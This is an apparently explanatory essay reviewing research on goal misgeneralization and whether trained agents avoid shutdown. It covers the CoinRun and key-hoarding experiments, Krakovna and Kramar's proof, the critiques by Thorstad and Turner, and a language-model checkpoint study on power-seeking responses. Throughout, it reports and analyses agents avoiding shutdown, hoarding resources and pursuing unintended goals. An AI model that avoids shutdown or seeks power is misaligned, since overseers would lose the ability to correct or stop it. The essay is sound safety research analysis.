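CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained neural networks to play it with PPO. During training, the coin was the only source of reward and was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still navigated skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

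In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal, even though every reward in training was correct. If the agent died or got stuck, that would be a capability failure instead. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by asking whether the agent's path is more likely to come from pursuing some reward function than from an arbitrary policy.

The share of levels in which an agent gets the coin can overstate how well it has learned to seek the coin, because an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it anyway. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small lead may come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

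A little variety in where the coin appears during training largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues' agents were much more likely to go for the coin when it was randomly placed in 2 per cent of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues trained an agent with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and it learned to find coins anywhere.

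Another of Langosco and colleagues' games comes closer to power-seeking. The agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening chests gives reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, yet the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. Hoarding the surplus keys gained them nothing, and the delay reduced their discounted reward. The researchers chose the reward function, so the result doesn't show how many random reward functions would produce hoarding.

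### From training to a set of possible goals

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of DeepMind used goal misgeneralization to argue that trained agents are likely to avoid shutdown in new situations. Their paper, *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, gives a five-step proof and includes no training runs.

1. Divide the environment's states into those the agent visited in training and those it didn't.
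2. Collect every reward function for which the agent's behaviour on the visited states is optimal. This is the training-compatible goal set. In CoinRun, it includes functions that reward reaching the coin and functions that reward reaching the end of the level.
3. Put the agent in a new state where one action leads to shutdown and the others lead to more states it has never visited.
4. Take any goal in the set that makes shutdown the best choice, and swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for an unvisited state that the agent can reach and keep returning to. The rewards for the visited states stay the same, so the new goal is also in the set, but it makes staying on the better choice.
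5. Count the states for which this swap works. If there are n of them, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set favour avoiding shutdown.

The last step is to apply Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability theorem to the goals an agent might have learned instead of the rewards a designer might choose.

The fourth step works because Krakovna and Kramar let the agent collect the reward for shutdown only once, whereas it can collect the other state's reward repeatedly. If γ is 0.9 and the other state is the far corner of the nine-cell grid, an agent that goes there and stays collects a discounted total of 6.6 times that corner's reward. If shutdown has a reward of 1 and is the best choice, the corner's reward can't be more than about 0.15. Swapping the two rewards then makes staying on worth at least 6.6 and shutdown worth at most 0.15.

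### The bound in the nine-cell example

Suppose the agents trained somewhere else, and a researcher then puts them at the start of the nine-cell example. A cell d steps from the entry corner counts towards n if the agent can make the equivalent of more than one visit to it:

γᵈ/(1 − γ) > 1.

At γ = 0.5, only the entry corner qualifies, because the cells next to it give exactly one visit. At γ = 0.7, every cell except the far corner qualifies, and at γ = 0.9 all nine do.

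| Discount factor | Cells that count (n) | Guaranteed share that avoid shutdown | Actual share with uniform IID rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1/2 | over 92% |
| 0.7 | 8 | 8/9 | over 98% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9/10 | over 99.9% |

The last column is calculated on the assumption that the learned goal gives every new state an independent reward between 0 and 1. The actual share is well above the guaranteed minimum because an agent usually receives a reward several times if it stays on, but only once if it shuts down.

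If the shutdown reward repeated forever, as in Turner and colleagues' model, the swap would be certain to work only for the entry corner. The guaranteed share would then be 1/2 at any discount factor γ below 1, although the actual share would still approach 90 per cent as γ approaches 1.

### Testing the assumptions

The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal uniformly at random from those compatible with the training data, that the goal's rewards are nonnegative, and that the agent can't return from the new state to any state it visited in training. Krakovna and Kramar list these as simplifications, along with a finite environment and a high discount factor, and invite others to relax them.

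The first assumption fails for the simplest learners, such as tabular Q-learning, which learns nothing about states it never visits. If all the value estimates start at zero, shutting down and entering the grid have equal estimates at the new start. If the code breaks ties at random, about half the agents would enter the grid, whatever the discount factor.

A neural network gives estimates for unfamiliar states, but those estimates may not be consistent with a single goal. PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different proxies for the reward in CoinRun. An agent may also not be competent at pursuing its goal in a new situation. The agents that Cullen and colleagues trained on ordinary reward missed about a third of the available coins in unfamiliar gridworlds.

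The assumption that rewards are nonnegative matters because shutdown ends the agent's rewards. If training never offered a way to stop, subtracting 1 from every reward would leave the best behaviour in training unchanged. So if negative rewards were allowed, every compatible goal with rewards between 0 and 1 would have a compatible partner with rewards between −1 and 0. As in the earlier comparison of reward ranges, farsighted agents avoid shutdown under the first kind of goal and choose it under the second. The assumption excludes the second kind, and nothing in the agent's training behaviour justifies that exclusion.

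The assumption that the agent can't return to familiar states seems stronger than necessary. Without it, the proof could still swap shutdown with the unfamiliar states, and n would count only those states. Most agents may avoid shutdown even when it is the only unfamiliar state. Suppose the reward for shutdown repeats, γ is close to 1, and the agent has learned in training which of the grid's nine cells is best. A shutdown state with an independent random reward beats that cell one time in ten, so 90 per cent of agents avoid shutdown.

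The proof also requires that the agent couldn't have reached the new states during training, a condition the paper doesn't list. Suppose an agent has learned to stay in a familiar room that gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and an untried door in the room leads to the new start. At γ = 0.9, staying is worth 4.5 from the next step onwards. A goal that gives 1 to shutdown and almost nothing to the grid is compatible with staying, because going through the door to shut down is worth only about 0.8. Swapping this goal's rewards for shutdown and the entry corner makes going through the door worth about 8. An agent with the new goal would have used the door in training, so the new goal isn't in the compatible set.

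In CoinRun, the condition holds because the experimenter chooses where the coin goes and the player cannot change that. The condition may fail for an agent that could have reached the new situation but never did. The compatible set then leaves out goals that value the new states highly, which are the goals that most favour staying on.

### If shutdown came up in training

If the agent met exactly the same choice in training, we already know what it will do, because every goal compatible with its training must favour the action it learned. Its behaviour is harder to predict when it has met shutdown before but now has new alternatives to it.

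Suppose the reward for shutdown repeats, γ is close to 1, and in training the agent chose shutdown over k other resting places. It now has to choose between the same shutdown state and the nine-cell grid. If all the rewards are independent draws, then

probability of choosing shutdown = (k + 1)/(k + 10).

There are k + 10 resting places, and shutdown is known from training to have the highest reward among k + 1 of them. Shutdown is therefore the best overall whenever the highest reward among all k + 10 belongs to one of those k + 1.

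| Alternatives rejected in training | Agents that choose shutdown |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 9 | 53% |
| 81 | 90% |

Experience with shutdown can therefore reverse the prediction, but it matters much less if the agent can collect the shutdown reward only once. In that case, at γ = 0.9, more than 99 per cent of agents would enter the grid even if shutdown had the highest possible reward.

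The table also assumes that the agent treats shutdown in the old and new situations as the same state. If each situation has its own shutdown state with an independent reward, the agent's choices in training don't predict its choice in the new situation. An agent that chose to shut down a thousand times in training would still have a 90% chance of avoiding shutdown at the next opportunity.

### Whether every compatible goal is equally likely

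Thorstad objects to this consequence in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (June 2026). It rests on an assumption he calls Equiprobable Training-Consistent Reward, under which an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to optimal behaviour in training. As a counterexample, he gives a person who comes across an unattended albino snake. Even if they have never seen one before, they will leave it alone because they have learned that stealing is wrong. Under the assumption, an agent trained not to steal goats or garden snakes would have learned nothing about albino snakes, and would be at least as likely to steal this one as to walk away.

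He argues that current systems learn features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases, though not perfectly. An agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests may therefore honour an unfamiliar one, especially if the request is urgent and comes with good reasons. He thinks it is reasonable to worry that training includes too few shutdown requests, but points out that this is a different argument from the theorem's. In a footnote, he adds that "equally likely" needs a more precise definition when there are infinitely many reward functions, for example by limiting and rounding the possible rewards.

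Langosco and colleagues' results also count against a uniform draw. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. If every new state had an independent reward, the agent would choose each object about half the time. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, almost eight standard errors above half. Their CoinRun results are less precise evidence for the same conclusion. Agents trained with different random seeds consistently went to the right-hand end of a new level, although most ways of assigning rewards to its states wouldn't send them there.

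Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that use simple features or give reward more often than the intended goal does. A bias towards simple goals could change the shutdown count.

It could reduce the number of separate rewards. Cells that share a reward count as one resting place, as in the earlier example with three coloured rows, so more agents shut down.

The bias could also make different agents learn the same goal. Suppose half the agents generalise to the new situation in the same simple way, and the rest draw independent random rewards for the new states. If the simple goal favours shutdown, 55 per cent of all agents shut down. If it favours the grid, only 5 per cent shut down. The number of cells then matters less than which outcome the simple goal favours.

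Giving each agent a different random reward function in training wouldn't average out this bias, because all the agents would have the same kind of network. An experimenter could test for the bias by training many networks on one reward function with different seeds, then putting them all in an unfamiliar nine-cell grid. If the goals were uniform draws and the agents were farsighted, those that entered the grid would spread evenly over the nine cells. Most of them going to the same cell would be evidence of a shared bias.

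### Whether reward becomes a goal at all

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes the computations inside a network during training, but the network needn't come to aim for reward. He later clarified that the essay is about algorithms such as PPO and REINFORCE.

In Turner's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as those for recognising and grabbing rubbish. The robot may later work out that the button causes these changes, but training has never strengthened a plan to press it, so Turner sees no reason to expect the robot to seize the button.

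Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but high reward in training can't show which goal an agent is pursuing. If the agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. The same ambiguity arises in CoinRun.

Turner argues that theorems guaranteeing an optimal policy don't show that trained agents will learn one in practice. Value iteration takes every distant reward into account, but a learning agent would have to reach such a reward to learn about it. He points out that an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so real agents won't explore that thoroughly.

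This objection is weak for the nine-cell example when agents are both trained and tested there, because an agent can try every action thousands of times without harm. It is much stronger for networks in large environments and for choices in new situations.

In a 2023 note, Turner called his earlier post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, "practically irrelevant to alignment" and wrote that he expected it to harm readers' intuitions unless they had already absorbed his essay on reward. He was less critical of the later work on retargetability, which he said had moved away from optimal policies and treated reward functions more realistically.

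Krakovna and Kramar cite the essay and address part of Turner's objection by allowing the learned goal to differ from the training reward. But in the online discussion of their paper, Turner argued that trained networks don't learn goals from the compatible set either. Before seeing the results for a maze agent trained with cheese in the top right corner, he predicted that it would head for that corner and look for cheese once there. A random compatible goal would almost never produce this behaviour.

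Krakovna agreed that the assumption was strong and that the compatible set doesn't predict an agent's behaviour in detail, but said it can predict a tendency to seek power. She also said that motivations built up by past rewards, as Turner describes them, could count as compatible goals in a broader sense, and she expected them to lead to some power-seeking too. Another participant argued that a policy can be optimal for a reward function that the network doesn't represent, so the theorem doesn't require the network to represent a goal.

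Turner replied that almost any behaviour fits some reward function after the fact, and that the useful test is whether the theory predicts behaviour in advance. He accepted that power-seeking follows from the paper's assumptions but denied that those assumptions are likely to hold. He still expected some goal-directed systems to converge on similar instrumental behaviour, but thought the paper gave no valid argument for this.

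The objection about internal representation can be answered, but the answer doesn't justify drawing reward functions uniformly. Without that justification, the fraction n/(n + 1) is a share of reward functions, not the probability that a trained agent avoids shutdown.

### When a means becomes an end

In the game with keys and chests, the agents learned to value a means for its own sake even though the reward function was correct. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy study a related error in the reward function itself in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025). They prove theorems about optimal policies in an environment with three states: a waiting state with a reward of 0, an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and a goal state with a large reward. The agent can stay in the intermediate state indefinitely, but after reaching the goal it returns to the waiting state, which is slow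 to leave.

For example, suppose the goal is worth 20 and each attempt to leave the waiting state succeeds one time in 100. A full cycle takes 102 time steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per time step. Suppose the reward function mistakenly gives the step +1 instead of −1. Under the mistaken reward, the cycle earns about 0.21 per time step, but staying at the step earns 1. The optimal policy for that reward therefore never reaches the goal and earns a true reward of −1 per time step, the worst possible result.

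Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a small fixed share of a state's future value into its reward has this effect, if the goal is valuable enough and the waiting state is slow enough to leave. Such mixing can happen when a system learns its reward function from people's choices. People may prefer one short sequence of behaviour to another because it ends in a promising position, but the standard method assumes they are judging only the rewards within the sequence. The paper cites an earlier experiment on Montezuma's Revenge in which an agent with a learned reward function stayed at the top of a ladder it was supposed to use to reach a key.

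The same error could lead an agent to avoid shutdown. If people want the agent to shut down, its reward function may also reward the steps that lead to shutdown. The agent could then get more reward by repeating those steps and never shutting down. Here the reward function itself favours staying on, whereas in the usual argument, survival is a means to other goals.

Unlike an experiment with random rewards, the paper samples no reward functions and trains no agents, and the error it describes requires a human goal that the reward function gets slightly wrong. The error also wouldn't change the first move of farsighted optimal agents in the nine-cell example if the reward for shutdown repeats. Mixing each state's normalised future value into its reward would raise the rewards of the poorer cells, but never above the best cell's, and would leave the rewards for the best cell and shutdown unchanged.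 The error is a risk in environments where the agent can't often return to the states it values most, but in the grid the agent can stay in the best cell.

### Checkpoints of a language model

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes a language model more likely to express power-seeking. It used OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers released checkpoints, or copies of the model saved at many points in training. The model went through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons between answers, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding.

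The researchers gave 16 checkpoints the same 76 tasks from the InstrumentalEval benchmark, which covers behaviours such as evading shutdown, self-replicating and deceiving people. They used another model, GPT-4o, to judge whether each response showed the behaviour being tested.

| Checkpoint | Responses judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% |
| After DPO, before RLVR | 38.2% |
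| RLVR step 200, the peak | 46.1% |
| RLVR step 800 | 22.4% |
| End of RLVR | 11.8% |

Alparslan and colleagues conclude that the rate rises early in RLVR and later falls below the level it had after supervised fine-tuning. The evidence is stronger for the fall than for the early rise. Most of the increase came from DPO, before RLVR began. The peak during RLVR may be noise, since the checkpoints on either side of it scored 34.2 and 38.2 per cent, no higher than the DPO model.

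Between supervised fine-tuning and the end of RLVR, 13 tasks changed from instrumental to not instrumental and three changed the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time. The paper's own p-values differ slightly between the abstract and the main text, but all are below 0.05. The larger 32B model's rate fell from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent between the same two stages. The researchers didn't test its intermediate checkpoints.

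The exact rates depend on the judge. A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 69 per cent of responses on average, but on only 55 per cent at the peak. The researchers also limited each response to 1,024 tokens (pieces of text). If the later checkpoints write longer reasoning, the limit may have cut off more of their responses before they reached a plan, which could explain some of the fall.

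This study tests a trained system on situations unlike the problems that RLVR rewarded, but it follows one family of models trained for one purpose. Successive checkpoints are stages of the same training run, not independent agents with different reward functions. The study also measures what a model writes about imagined scenarios, where no action has consequences. The fall is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always increases such behaviour, but it can't show what share of reward functions would increase it. Estimating that share would require repeating the final stage of training with many different rewards.
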